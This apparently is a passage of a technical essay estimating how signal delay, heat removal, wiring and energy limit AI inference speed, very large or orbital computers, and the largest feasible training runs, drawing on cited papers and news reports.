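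Some companies build chips to generate text quickly. Nvidia's Groq LPU keeps the model's parameters in memory on the chip itself, which is much faster to read than off-chip memory but holds far less. Davies and colleagues modelled a similar chip with 512 megabytes of memory, and Llama 405B would need about 800 of them to store its parameters. They also modelled a processor made from a whole silicon wafer. It could synchronise in 0.8 microseconds, but each wafer holds only 11 gigabytes, so the model would fill about 37 of them. They estimate that near-future designs, including these two and memory stacked in layers, could give one user 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second with long texts.

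Most services run far below such speeds because their operators choose to. *Human-less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the industry's target as 10 to 20 tokens per second, which is enough to keep ahead of a reader. Beyond that, operators gain more from serving many users at once than from serving each one faster, since the chips can read the parameters once and use them for everyone's next token. LIMINAL estimates that, with Llama 405B and long texts, the same 128 chips can generate 743 tokens per second for one user or 42 for each of about 380 users. A model split by layers across 5,000 km would therefore be about as fast as an ordinary chatbot, but far slower than one built for speed.

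### Guessing several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding reduces how often a model has to wait. As *Callo* (2026) describes the method, a drafter, usually a smaller and faster model, proposes the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one forward pass. If the large model always picks the highest-scoring token, it keeps the draft up to the first token that differs from its own choice and replaces that token with its own. If the whole draft matches, it adds one more token. If the large model instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, a modified test keeps those probabilities unchanged. In both cases, a poor draft wastes time but doesn't change how the large model chooses tokens.

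Checking five tokens takes little longer than writing one, because the chips spend most of a pass reading parameters and need to read them only once. The gain depends on how often the drafter is right. If each guess has an independent chance a of being correct and the drafter proposes n tokens, one pass yields on average

1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ

tokens. With four guesses and an 80% chance for each, this is about 3.4. The model split by layers across 5,000 km would then write about 67 tokens per second instead of 20, before counting the time to draft them. Longer drafts bring less and less. At 80% accuracy the average can never exceed 5 tokens per pass, because sooner or later the drafter makes a mistake and the large model has to correct it.

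Using a nearby drafter to predict a distant part's results weakens the premise that a unified mind needs its parts to exchange results between all its steps. The system has to wait for the distant part only when the drafter cannot predict its result. Much ordinary text is easy to predict, and for that text the system can do many steps per exchange with the distant part. When the reasoning takes an unexpected turn, the drafter predicts wrongly and the full delay returns.

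### Reading the prompt in one place and replying from another

A model first processes all the prompt's tokens together, a stage called prefill, and then writes its reply one token at a time, a stage called decode. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) explains that operators often run the two stages on separate machines because arithmetic limits prefill and memory limits decode. The prefill machines must then send the key-value cache to the decode machines. Most of this transfer can take place during prefill if they send each layer's share as soon as it is ready, but if they wait until the end, the whole transfer delays the first token of the reply.

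*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, puts the two stages in separate clusters joined by a link of about 100 gigabits per second. In its case study, a cluster of 32 H200 GPUs processes prompts longer than about 19,400 tokens. A second cluster of 64 H20s, which have less computing power, processes the shorter prompts and generates all the replies. The study estimates that this system could serve 54% more requests than 96 H20s in one cluster, or about 15% more for the same money, and would halve the average wait for the first token. These results come from a calculation based on measured speeds, not from a full trial.

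Bandwidth is the main obstacle, and latency hardly matters. For a prompt of 32,000 tokens, Moonshot's trillion-parameter model takes 1.84 seconds to build a cache of about 735 megabytes. The link could carry that in 0.06 seconds, and a distance of 5,000 km would add only 0.025 seconds. The caches are this small only because most of the model's layers use a form of attention that stores a fixed amount of data however long the text is. A 512-GPU prefill cluster running MiniMax-M2.5, a model without such layers, would send out 3.8 terabits per second, 38 times the link's capacity.

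The arrangement works over long distances because it needs one large transfer per reply instead of an exchange for every token. The reply is written within one cluster. Ling et al. (2026) made a similar choice in *KVCompass*, a system that shares cached prompts between servers on three continents. When they tested it with separate prefill and decode machines, they always kept both in the same region. Operators can thus spread their service over several sites while each chain of thought runs in one place.

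### Could dedicated silicon think a million times faster?

Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, argues that comparing a GPU's clock speed with the firing rate of neurons is misleading, because a GPU does nothing useful in a single tick. Erdil gives the example of Nvidia's A100, which takes about 30 ticks to read from or write to even its nearest cache. Neurons fire between one and a hundred times per second and a GPU's clock ticks about a billion times per second, so people sometimes conclude that an AI must think millions of times faster than a person. The ten-million-fold speed in the earlier example of a fragmenting mind relied on this kind of comparison.

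In a test by Taneja and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B ran through its 32 layers in 1.43 milliseconds, or about 45 microseconds per layer. If we equate one layer, generously and very roughly, with a one-millisecond nerve impulse, the model was about 22 times faster than a brain.

A commenter who works on AI chips replied that this slowness comes from sharing hardware. A GPU reuses the same arithmetic units for different parameters and has to fetch the parameters each time. A machine could instead have a separate multiplier for every parameter, much as a brain has a separate synapse for every connection. The commenter estimated that building this for a model with 175 billion parameters would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. Such a machine could run at the chip's clock speed, roughly a million times faster than neurons.

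The objection to this proposal was that the machine would be too big. With 10¹⁵ units, closer to some estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain, the silicon would cover about 2 square kilometres. Light takes over 3 microseconds to travel one kilometre, so a clock whose signal had to reach every part on each tick could tick at most 300,000 times per second. That would make the machine 300 times faster than a brain, or less if a signal had to cross it more than once per tick.

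The commenter answered that nobody would run such a machine on one clock. Large chips already have separate clock regions. Each group of chips would compute one layer at full speed and pass the result to the next by optical fibre. A larger machine would have more delay between regions, but the work inside each region would not slow down. The commenter's estimate divided a human reaction of 300 milliseconds into 187 layers and allowed ten ticks for each. It assumed only one metre of cable in total.

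The point about clocks is correct, but one metre of cable is far too little. At about 800 square millimetres per chip, the silicon for the 175-billion-parameter model would cover about 250 square metres. Divided equally among 187 layers, that area gives each layer a square more than a metre wide. Every output of a layer can depend on every input, so signals have to cross each layer before the next can finish. If they cross each square once, the total path is √(area × layers). The last column compares the time for one full pass with the 300-millisecond reaction, assuming that signals take 5 microseconds per kilometre and each layer takes ten ticks of an H100's clock.

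| Machine | Silicon area | Signal path | Travel time | Computing time | Speed relative to a brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion units | 250 m² | 216 m | 1.1 microseconds | 1.1 microseconds | 140,000× |
| 10¹⁵ units | 2 km² | 19 km | 97 microseconds | 1.1 microseconds | 3,000× |

So the kilometre-wide machine would be about ten times faster than the single-clock limit, but more than 300 times slower than the claimed million-fold speedup. It would spend about 99% of each pass moving signals. Separate clocks let each region work at full speed, but a single chain of thought has to pass through the regions in order, so every metre between them adds delay. Stacking the chips would shorten the path, if the builders could remove the heat.

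These estimates assume that a pass through 187 layers accomplishes as much as a human reaction, and nobody knows whether it does. A pocket calculator multiplies much faster than a person or a language model, but few people would say it thinks faster. Cost is another obstacle, because one chain would use only one of the 187 layers at a time and leave over 99% of the silicon idle. The commenter accepted that slower, shared hardware gives far more value for the money.

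## Heat and wiring as limits on packing

A machine with 2 square kilometres of silicon is slow mainly because the silicon lies flat. Stacked in sheets 0.8 millimetres thick, the same silicon would form a solid block less than 12 metres wide, which a signal could cross in about 60 nanoseconds instead of 7 microseconds. But if the sheets gave off as much heat per unit area as an Nvidia H100 chip, the block would produce about 1.7 terawatts, nearly half the world's average electricity output. More than 200,000 watts would have to leave through each square centimetre of its surface. The block would also have no room for pipes or wires.

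So delay rewards a builder for packing parts closely, while heat and wiring force them apart.

### Cooling through the surface

Consider a ball of hardware of radius R that produces P watts of heat per cubic metre. Its total heat is 4πR³P/3. If it can lose heat only by radiation, each square metre of its surface gives off at most σT⁴ watts, where T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The whole surface then gives off 4πR²σT⁴. This matches the heat produced when

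R = 3σT⁴/P

*Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* sets the maximum temperature T at 3,600 K, above which molecular matter melts, to find the largest ball that could exist at all. Any larger ball would get hotter than T. Real chips have to stay closer to 350 K, or 77 °C.

| Heat produced | Largest radius at 3,600 K | Largest radius at 350 K |
|---|---|---|
| 100 watts per cubic centimetre, a dense processor | 29 cm | 26 micrometres |
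| 0.014 watts per cubic centimetre, a human brain | 2 km | 18 cm |

At a realistic temperature, a ball of solid processor that cooled itself only by radiation would be narrower than a human hair. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that heat spreads freely inside the ball and that none arrives from outside. The radius grows with the fourth power of the temperature, so the volume grows with the twelfth power, and doubling the temperature would allow 4,096 times as much hardware. Chips can't run that hot, so every large computer has to pump its heat out.

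### Making room for coolant

Pipes take up space that could have held processors. The same essay describes this with an equation for V(R), the volume of computing hardware inside radius R:

V′(R) = 4πR² − PV(R)/X

Here X is the heat that one square metre of pipe cross-section can carry away. Each thin shell added to the ball has an area of 4πR², but part of that area must go to pipes that carry out all the heat from further in. If k stands for P/X, the solution is

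V = 4π(k²R² − 2kR + 2 − 2e⁻ᵏᴿ)/k³

In a large ball the first term outweighs the others, so the share of the volume left for computing is about 3/(kR). Doubling the radius halves that share, so the amount of computing hardware grows only with the square of the radius.

The worked example uses hypothetical quantum-dot circuits that give off 61,787 watts per cubic metre and sets X to 100,000 watts per square metre. For a radius of 1 km, the formula gives about 20 million cubic metres of computing hardware, or 0.5% of the ball's volume. The essay gives 7.7 million, which doesn't follow from its formula.

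The choice of X matters far more than this slip. The essay sets X to 100,000, from the top of a range for heat passing from a solid surface into a moving liquid, per degree of temperature difference. X should be the heat that the liquid carries along the pipe, which can be much greater. Water absorbs 4.2 joules per cubic centimetre for each degree it warms. If it flows at 1 metre per second and warms by 10 degrees, it carries 42 million watts per square metre. At that rate, computing hardware could fill about 55% of the same ball, with equal space allowed for the incoming cold water.

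So a kilometre-wide machine need not be almost entirely plumbing. The 1/R rule still holds, but it becomes a serious limit only at a larger size or a higher power density. If the water stayed the same but the processors gave off 100 watts per cubic centimetre, they would fill 6% of a ball with a radius of only 10 metres and produce 25 gigawatts of heat.

### The least heat a computation can give off

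Better circuits give off less heat per operation, but ordinary circuits can't reduce it to zero. When a computer erases a bit, it turns two possible states into one. The second law of thermodynamics requires the lost disorder to appear elsewhere, usually as heat. The minimum, called the Landauer limit, is k_B T ln 2 per bit, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Sandberg calculates that even at this limit, a molecular computer with 10¹² bits per cubic centimetre, switching 10¹⁵ times per second, would give off 2.8 million watts per cubic centimetre and vaporise.

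Present chips are far from the physical limit on energy efficiency. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put the H100 at about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. Each operation therefore uses about 0.7 trillionths of a joule, about 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. Much of this gap will remain in any conventional chip, because even a 4-bit operation needs somewhere between 30 and 3,000 transistor switches, each switch needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the minimum energy to work reliably, and the wires use energy too.

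Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips can become about 200 times more efficient than the H100, give or take a factor of five. Efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that pace the improvement would take around 20 years. According to Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*, Nvidia's design for a 100-megawatt site holds about 40,000 of its Rubin GPUs and performs 2 × 10²¹ 4-bit operations per second. That is 20 trillion operations per joule, including cooling and other overheads. The ceiling estimated by Ho and colleagues is about 235 times higher.

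### Running slower to stay cool

The Landauer limit applies only to computers that erase information. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, and the gate has lost the information about which pair it was. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run backwards. Once it has copied out its answer, it can undo its intermediate steps instead of erasing their results. Any program can run this way with some extra time and memory.

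In practice, a reversible circuit gives off some heat, but the heat per operation falls as the circuit slows down. Earley (2020), in *Engines of Parsimony*, worked out how much computing this allows in a region with surface area A and volume V. If every part runs at speed s, the heat per operation is proportional to s, so the rate of heat production per unit of volume is proportional to s². Cooling limits the total rate, which is proportional to s²V, to a fixed multiple of A. The highest speed is therefore proportional to √(A/V), and the total rate of computing, which is proportional to sV, can grow only as √(AV).

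A conventional computer's rate can grow only in proportion to its surface area A, as the equation for coolant pipes also implies. A reversible computer's rate can grow in proportion to √(AV), where V is its volume. If both machines become ten times larger in every dimension, the conventional one can run 100 times as fast and the reversible one 316 times as fast. Earley proves that no computer can scale better than √(AV), apart from corrections at extremely small and astronomical sizes.

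In the kilometre-radius example, quantum-dot circuits running at 3% of full speed would each give off a thousandth of the heat. Even with the essay's pessimistic value for X, computing hardware would fill 86% of the ball instead of 0.5%. Compared with the full-speed machine, the slower one would have about 178 times as much hardware, perform 5.6 times as many operations per second in total, and give off less than a fifth of the heat.

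Reversible computing increases the total work a large machine can do, but a single chain of thought inside it takes longer. Each part's speed falls as 1/√R, where R is the machine's radius, while the time a signal takes to cross the machine grows in proportion to R. The latency ratio therefore still rises in proportion to √R.

Some heat is unavoidable even then. Correcting an error destroys information, because several faulty states become the same correct one. Sandberg argues that deep energy barriers, such as those of molecular bonds, would make errors from thermal noise very rare, but cosmic rays and faults would still cause some errors. A computer also can't undo what it learns from an unpredictable outside world, so it must eventually erase some of that information. Ho and colleagues leave reversible circuits out of their estimate because the hardware would need substantial redesign.

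### Why wiring outgrows the parts it joins

If every processor in a machine had its own link to every other processor, N processors would need N(N − 1)/2 links. That is 2,556 links for 72 processors and about 5 billion for 100,000. Engineers avoid this by sending messages through switches, or by linking each processor only to its neighbours and passing messages from one to the next.

The volume of wiring still grows faster than the volume of the machine. Doubling the width of a spherical machine makes room for eight times as many parts. If each part keeps a fixed number of long links, there are also eight times as many links, each twice as long. The wiring then takes up 16 times the space, so the machine has to be wider still. Once wiring fills most of the volume, the number of parts grows only with the square of the radius, as it does when conventional hardware has to make room for coolant.

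Sandberg's 1999 paper describes an extreme case called Zeus, a ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 km and 1.8 times the Earth's mass. Its nodes are 0.3 millimetres wide, and each is a small cluster of processors and memory. A node has about 100 links, of which 99% go to nearby nodes. The other 1% are optical channels that run an average of 12,000 km through the interior. Each channel is only 100 nanometres wide, but it is so long that it takes up about 4,400 times as much space as a node. There is one channel for every two nodes, so the channels together take up about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes.

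The nodes form a layer 1,350 metres thick on the outside of the ball, and almost everything beneath them is wiring. Sandberg chose this layout because it needs the least wire and puts the parts that produce heat near the surface. His other figures imply about 5 × 10²⁸ nodes. The paper's stated total of 5 × 10³⁷ would take up more than 400,000 times the volume of Zeus. The channels may be too thin, since they are narrower than the wavelength of visible light. If they were a micrometre wide, Zeus would have room for only a hundredth as many nodes, in a layer about 14 metres thick.

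Heat limits Zeus as severely as wiring does. At its planned temperature of 4 K, its whole surface can radiate only about 10 gigawatts into space. Each node could then erase only about 5,000 bits per second while switching a trillion times per second, so nearly all of its computation would have to be reversible.

### Wiring in brains

Brains have a similar layout. Grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and most local connections, covers the outside of the cortex, and the long fibres run through the white matter underneath. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* argues that this separation minimises delay in a densely connected network. Mixing thick bundles of long fibres into the grey matter would push neighbouring neurons apart and lengthen their local connections. The theory uses the number of connections per neuron and the thickness of the fibres to predict a cortex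 about 1 millimetre thick, which is roughly what anatomists find.

*A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter* (Zhang and Sejnowski, 2000) found that white matter grows faster than grey matter as brains get larger. Across 59 species, white-matter volume rose with grey-matter volume to the power 1.23, so ten times as much grey matter came with about 17 times as much white matter. *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species* (Puxeddu, Faskowitz and colleagues, 2024) used brain scans of 201 animals and found an exponent of 1.16, or about 14 times as much white matter for ten times as much grey.

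Both powers are lower than simple geometry would suggest. If the number of long fibres grew in proportion to grey matter, and their length in proportion to the width of the brain, the power would be 4/3 and the increase 22-fold. One likely reason for the difference is that large brains have relatively few long connections. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* (Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 primate species whose brains vary 350-fold in size. The larger brains had sparser long-range connections and more local clusters, and signals needed more steps to travel between areas.

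The word "universal" in Zhang and Sejnowski's title is probably too strong. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* found that rodents and primates follow separate curves, and *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* also rejects a single rule for all mammals. The exact exponent matters less here than the fact that large brains have evolved to give more of their space to wiring and are still less densely connected.

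### The energy cost of moving data

Wires also add to the heat. To send a bit along a wire, a chip has to charge the wire, and the energy this takes grows with the wire's length. Smaller transistors use less energy, but a centimetre of wire has needed about the same charge at a given voltage for well over a decade. Wires probably now account for most of the energy chips use. Spacing them further apart would reduce the charge they need, but the chip would be larger and signals would take longer to cross it.

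The table shows the energy needed to move one 16-bit number, converted from figures by Ho and colleagues. A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule.

| Action | Energy | Equivalent in 16-bit operations |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation | 0.15 picojoules | 1 |
| Move the number across a chip | 9.6 picojoules | 64 |
| Fetch it from main memory | 80 picojoules | 530 |
| Send it to another chip | 16 to 160 picojoules | 110 to 1,070 |

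Llama 405B, the Meta model used in the earlier speed estimates, reads about 380 gigabytes to write one token for one user. At these rates, the reading uses about 15 joules and the arithmetic about 0.1. A machine built to run one chain of thought as fast as possible can't spread the reading energy across many users. Most of its heat would come from moving data, so a more efficient multiplier would barely reduce the heat.

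### Chips and racks today

An H100 uses up to 700 watts and has an area of 814 square millimetres. That is about 86 watts per square centimetre, roughly ten times the power density of an electric cooking ring. A chip can run at this density because it is thin and lies flat against a metal plate that draws the heat away.

Stacking processors removes that advantage. A one-centimetre cube of H100 silicon would produce around 1,100 watts of heat, or about 180 for each square centimetre of its surface. In a cube ten times wider, each square centimetre would have to pass ten times as much. Coolant channels between the layers would help, but they would thicken the stack and lengthen the connections that stacking was meant to shorten. Manufacturers already stack a dozen or so memory chips, which is easier because memory runs much cooler than processors.

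The next limit is the rack. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, from 2025, holds 72 GPUs and uses about 120 kilowatts. To remove that much heat with air that warms by 10 degrees, fans would have to move about 10 cubic metres of air per second. Water would need a flow of only about 3 litres per second, because it holds some 3,500 times as much heat per unit of volume, which is why the rack uses liquid cooling. In 2025 Nvidia announced a 600-kilowatt rack for 2027.

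Even these racks consist mostly of memory, circuit boards, power supplies, cables, pipes and empty space. The GPU silicon in an NVL72 would fit in a small cup, while the rack takes up about 1.4 cubic metres. Averaged over its whole volume, the rack produces only about six times as much heat per cubic metre as a human brain.

Cooling a rack well also lets more processors share one fast network. Copper cables can carry the fastest signals only a metre or two, so the number of GPUs they can join depends on how many the builder can keep cool within that distance. The 72 GPUs in an NVL72 communicate over about 5,000 copper cables. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2024 that optical links would have added 20 kilowatts to the rack's power use. Google's Ironwood chips form groups of up to 9,216, but each chip connects directly only to its neighbours, so messages to distant chips have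 to pass through others.

Optical links reach much further but need devices that convert electrical signals into light and back. These usually sit in plug-in modules at the edge of a switch, some distance from the chip. Co-packaged optics puts them beside the chip, so the electrical signal travels only a short way. Nvidia said in 2025 that this cuts the power for a 1.6-terabit-per-second connection from 30 watts to 9, or from about 19 picojoules per bit to 6. If such links become cheap and reliable, a fast network could extend over many racks, and builders would have less reason to concentrate so much heat in a single rack.

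Spreading out would add little travel time at present speeds. A rack with eight times the volume would be twice as wide, adding about 10 nanoseconds to a crossing. That is a tiny fraction of the 6.7 microseconds that each all-reduce took in the tests by Taneja and colleagues. For now, heat and wiring limit tightly connected groups mainly through the cost of fast links.

### Cooling computers in orbit

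A computer in space has no air or water around it to carry heat away, so it must radiate all its heat. At 300 K (27 °C), a perfect radiator gives off 459 watts per square metre. A 1-gigawatt datacentre would therefore need 2.2 square kilometres of radiator facing away from the Sun and the Earth, or half that area of panel if both sides radiate. Absorbed sunlight would increase the area needed.

Practical designs differ mainly in how hot the radiator runs. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) estimates that a radiator at 350 K needs about 1,500 square metres per megawatt, or 1.5 square kilometres for a gigawatt, not counting heat from the surroundings. Raising the temperature to 385 K would cut the area by nearly a third, if the chips could run that hot. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) describes a much smaller design, in which each node removes about 2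 kilowatts with a 5 kg panel measuring 2 by 3 metres. Removing a gigawatt would take half a million of these nodes.

Companies have begun to act on such plans. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission approved Starmind, SpaceX's project to launch up to a million datacentre satellites. The L.A. Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that Amazon's satellite business, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had opposed the project, and that objections included the risk of collisions. The first satellite must be working by November 2033. UA.News' *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Elon Musk hopes to start launching in the third quarter of 2027 and that Blue Origin has applied to launch up to 51,600 satellites.

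Newcomer's *The New Space Race* reports that in October 2026 a SpaceX rocket launched an experimental Google satellite carrying four of Google's AI chips. Google plans to launch satellites with about one rack of computing capacity each in early 2029, according to its *We're partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch*.

Starmind's cooling looks possible, but with little margin. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* describes satellites with 110 square metres of double-sided radiator and up to 250 kilowatts of electrical power. Live Trading News gives an average of 175 kilowatts for the computers. If both sides radiated perfectly and absorbed nothing, the panels would have to run at about 71 °C at average power and 103 °C at peak power. Real panels would have to be hotter, and the chips hotter than the panels,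 so the satellites could probably hold peak power only briefly unless their chips tolerate unusually high temperatures.

These satellites avoid a giant radiator by dividing the hardware into small units. At Nvidia's ratio of power to chips, each Starmind satellite could run about 70 Rubin GPUs, roughly the number that a fast network connects within one rack on the ground. A model that fits on one satellite could keep its most frequent exchanges on board.

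*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) instead proposes a 16-megawatt satellite with chips spread over the whole area of its solar panels, so that each chip's heat could escape nearby without heavy pumps and pipes. The radiating side would give off about 370 watts per square metre at 20 to 30 °C, so it would need an area of about 43,000 square metres, equal to a square more than 200 metres wide. A signal in ordinary fibre would take about a microsecond to cross that square. This is most of the 1.5 microseconds that Davies and colleagues allow for a whole synchronisation in a large group of chips, so the layout would simplify cooling but slow down a model that used every chip at once.

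## The largest training run that delay allows

Each training step processes millions of tokens at once, but the steps have to happen in order because each one starts from the parameters that the previous one produced. A company that wants a finished model within a few months can therefore run only a limited number of steps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used this limit to estimate the largest training run that could finish by a deadline, however many processors it used. They call this maximum the latency wall and measure it in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run performs.

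### Why larger models need shorter steps

A larger model needs more text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that a given amount of arithmetic produces the best model when training uses about 20 tokens per parameter. This is called the Chinchilla rule, after a model they trained.

The batch size is the number of tokens in one training step. If it stays the same, a model with 100 times as many parameters needs 100 times as many steps. With batches of 4 million tokens, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 500,000 steps, so each step of a three-month run can take up to 16 seconds. A model with 10 trillion parameters needs 50 million steps, so each can take only 0.16 seconds. Extra processors shorten a step by sharing its arithmetic, but the messages between them take as long as before.

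### Deriving the wall

Suppose a model has N parameters, the batch size is B tokens, and the run must finish in time t. The Chinchilla rule gives the number of tokens, and dividing by the batch size gives the number of steps:

tokens = 20N

steps = 20N / B

Sharing the available time equally among the steps gives the longest that each can take:

longest step = t·B / (20N)

The shortest possible step depends on the number of layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume tensor parallelism, with its four exchanges per layer in each training step. Each exchange follows a large matrix multiplication, and all of these must happen in sequence. (The backward pass involves other multiplications too, but processors can do these at the same time.) If "latency" stands for the least time that one multiplication and its exchange can take, then

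shortest step = 4 · layers · latency

The run can finish on time only if the shortest possible step is no longer than the longest allowed one:

4 · layers · latency ≤ t·B / (20N)

Rearranging this gives the largest possible model:

N ≤ t·B / (80 · layers · latency)

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set the latency at 9 microseconds. In their tests, an Nvidia A100 GPU needed at least 4.5 microseconds for any matrix multiplication, however small, and they allow about as much again for the network. Epoch AI combines this with 120 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and a run of three months, or 7.9 million seconds:

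N ≤ (7.9 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10⁶) / (80 × 120 × 9 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁴

The model would have about 400 trillion parameters (N) and train on 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the run would take 6 × N × 20N = 120N², or about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. It would consist of nearly 2 billion steps of about 4 milliseconds each. The largest known run when Epoch AI published this estimate in 2024 was about 400,000 times smaller.

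Distance between processors lowers the limit on the size of a training run. Suppose the processors that share each layer are 5,000 km apart and each exchange takes 25 milliseconds. A step then takes at least 12 seconds, and the largest model that delay allows has about 130 billion parameters and takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, less than a twentieth of the largest run in 2024. No engineer would divide a run this way, because splitting the text or the layers between sites needs far fewer exchanges between them. Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues (2026), in *DistP*, study a method in which copies of a model train separately for many steps before they merge.

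### Efficiency falls long before the wall

Well before a training run reaches the limit set by latency, its processors start to spend more time moving data than calculating. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that this happens at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a three-month run on Nvidia H100 GPUs, a thousandth of the compute at the latency limit. A run of that size corresponds to a model with around 15 trillion parameters, and Epoch AI expected the largest runs to reach that size in about three years.

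Each GPU's share of a matrix multiplication shrinks as the cluster grows, which eventually leaves its arithmetic units waiting for data. Multiplying two d-by-d matrices takes about 2d³ operations but moves only about 3d² numbers to and from memory, so the arithmetic takes longer than the data transfer when d is large. On an H100 at 8-bit precision, the two take equal time when d is about 900, and below that size the transfer takes longer.

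Under the Chinchilla rule, total arithmetic grows with the square of the number of parameters, so a run with a fixed deadline needs a cluster that grows at the same rate. The arithmetic in one layer for one batch grows only about as fast as the number of parameters. Engineers therefore have to split each layer's arithmetic into smaller pieces as models grow, which also increases the traffic between GPUs.

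Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a program that searches for the fastest way to divide a run among a given number of GPUs. They set the limit at the point where each GPU falls below 80% of what it could sustain alone. The limit for the older A100 is 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, slightly higher than for the H100, because Nvidia improved the H100's arithmetic more than its memory and links.

A developer can pass the bandwidth limit by paying for more hardware. Doubling the cluster still makes training roughly 60 to 70% faster when bandwidth is the bottleneck, but no faster at the latency wall. Cost may stop developers before latency does, since Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

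### What happens when the assumptions change

The largest N is proportional to the batch size and the time available, and inversely proportional to depth and latency. The wall in FLOP is proportional to N squared, so a tenfold error in any of these four quantities moves it a hundredfold. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Effect on the wall | New wall, in FLOP |
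|---|---|---|
| Run of 6 months instead of 3 | 4 times higher | 8 × 10³¹ |
| 2 tokens per parameter instead of 20 | 10 times higher | 2 × 10³² |
| 200 tokens per parameter | 10 times lower | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Latency of 0.9 microseconds instead of 9 | 100 times higher | 2 × 10³³ |
| 60 layers instead of 120 | 4 times higher | 8 × 10³¹ |
| Batches of 100 million tokens instead of 4 million | 625 times higher | 10³⁴ |
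| Model that uses 1 in 32 of its parameters for each token | 32 times lower | 6 × 10²⁹ |

Training on less text per parameter takes fewer steps, but a smaller model trained on more text would perform better for the same amount of arithmetic. Epoch AI therefore doubts that developers would use this method to get past the latency limit. Many developers now use more text per parameter instead, because smaller models are cheaper to run. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters that the US company Arcee AI trained on 17 trillion tokens, about 42 per parameter.

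The best balance between model size and amount of training text could change close to the wall. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) compared ways to reach the same quality quickly. A small model trained on extra text can finish first if steps take longer for larger models, but a large model trained on less text finishes first if only the number of steps matters. The large model uses more arithmetic. Conditions at the wall are closer to the case where only the number of steps matters, so a developer with hardware to spare might accept the extra arithmetic.

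Erdil and Schneider-Joseph regard a tenfold cut in hardware latency, to 0.9 microseconds, as about the most that anything like current technology could achieve, because 0.9 microseconds is only a few times longer than a GPU takes to read its own memory. That cut alone would raise the efficiency limit only from 2 × 10²⁸ to 10²⁹ FLOP. Connecting every GPU with the links that Nvidia uses inside a server would instead raise it to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and doing both would raise it to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP.

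Latency already slows some real training runs, though engineers can fix much of the problem in software. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes training the Apertus models on up to 4,096 GPUs. The GPUs made many small exchanges, and the fixed delay in each one added up even when the links had bandwidth to spare. The engineers merged small gradient exchanges into fewer, larger ones. After this and other changes, tests with a 70-billion-parameter model showed about 80% of the ideal speedup at 4,096 GPUs.

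Erdil and Schneider-Joseph fitted a formula to the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained and found that the number of layers grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.27. The formula gives 120 layers for a model the size of Llama 405B, which has 126, and about 770 for a model with 400 trillion parameters. If depth followed this formula while batches stayed at 4 million tokens, the largest training run that delay allows would fall to about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI holds depth and batch size fixed because it expects larger batches to cancel out most of the effect of extra depth.

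A designer could make each layer wider instead of adding layers, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much this would reduce quality. Recent models are shallower than the formula predicts from their total size. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters and 61 layers, whereas the formula gives 174. But the model uses only 49 billion parameters for each token, and for that number the formula gives 68 layers. So this is better evidence that sparse models can stay shallow than that very wide layers work well.

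### How large a batch can usefully be

Batch size is the most important of these assumptions. A gradient computed from a small batch is a noisy estimate of how the parameters should change. At first, doubling the batch improves the estimate enough to halve the number of steps the model needs. Once the estimate is accurate, extra tokens barely reduce the number of steps. The critical batch size is roughly the size at which larger batches stop helping much.

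McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described the trade-off with an equation that we can write in two parts:

tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + B / B_crit)

steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + B_crit / B)

At the critical batch size, B_crit, training takes twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of steps. A batch ten times larger takes 11 times the minimum tokens and 1.1 times the minimum steps, so the developer would process 5.5 times as many tokens to cut the number of steps by 45%. Even an infinite batch could only halve the number of steps needed at B_crit.

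McCandlish and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows as a model improves. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined this with the Chinchilla results and assumed that the critical batch size grows as N to the power ⅓, which is close to the rate at which they found that model depth grows.

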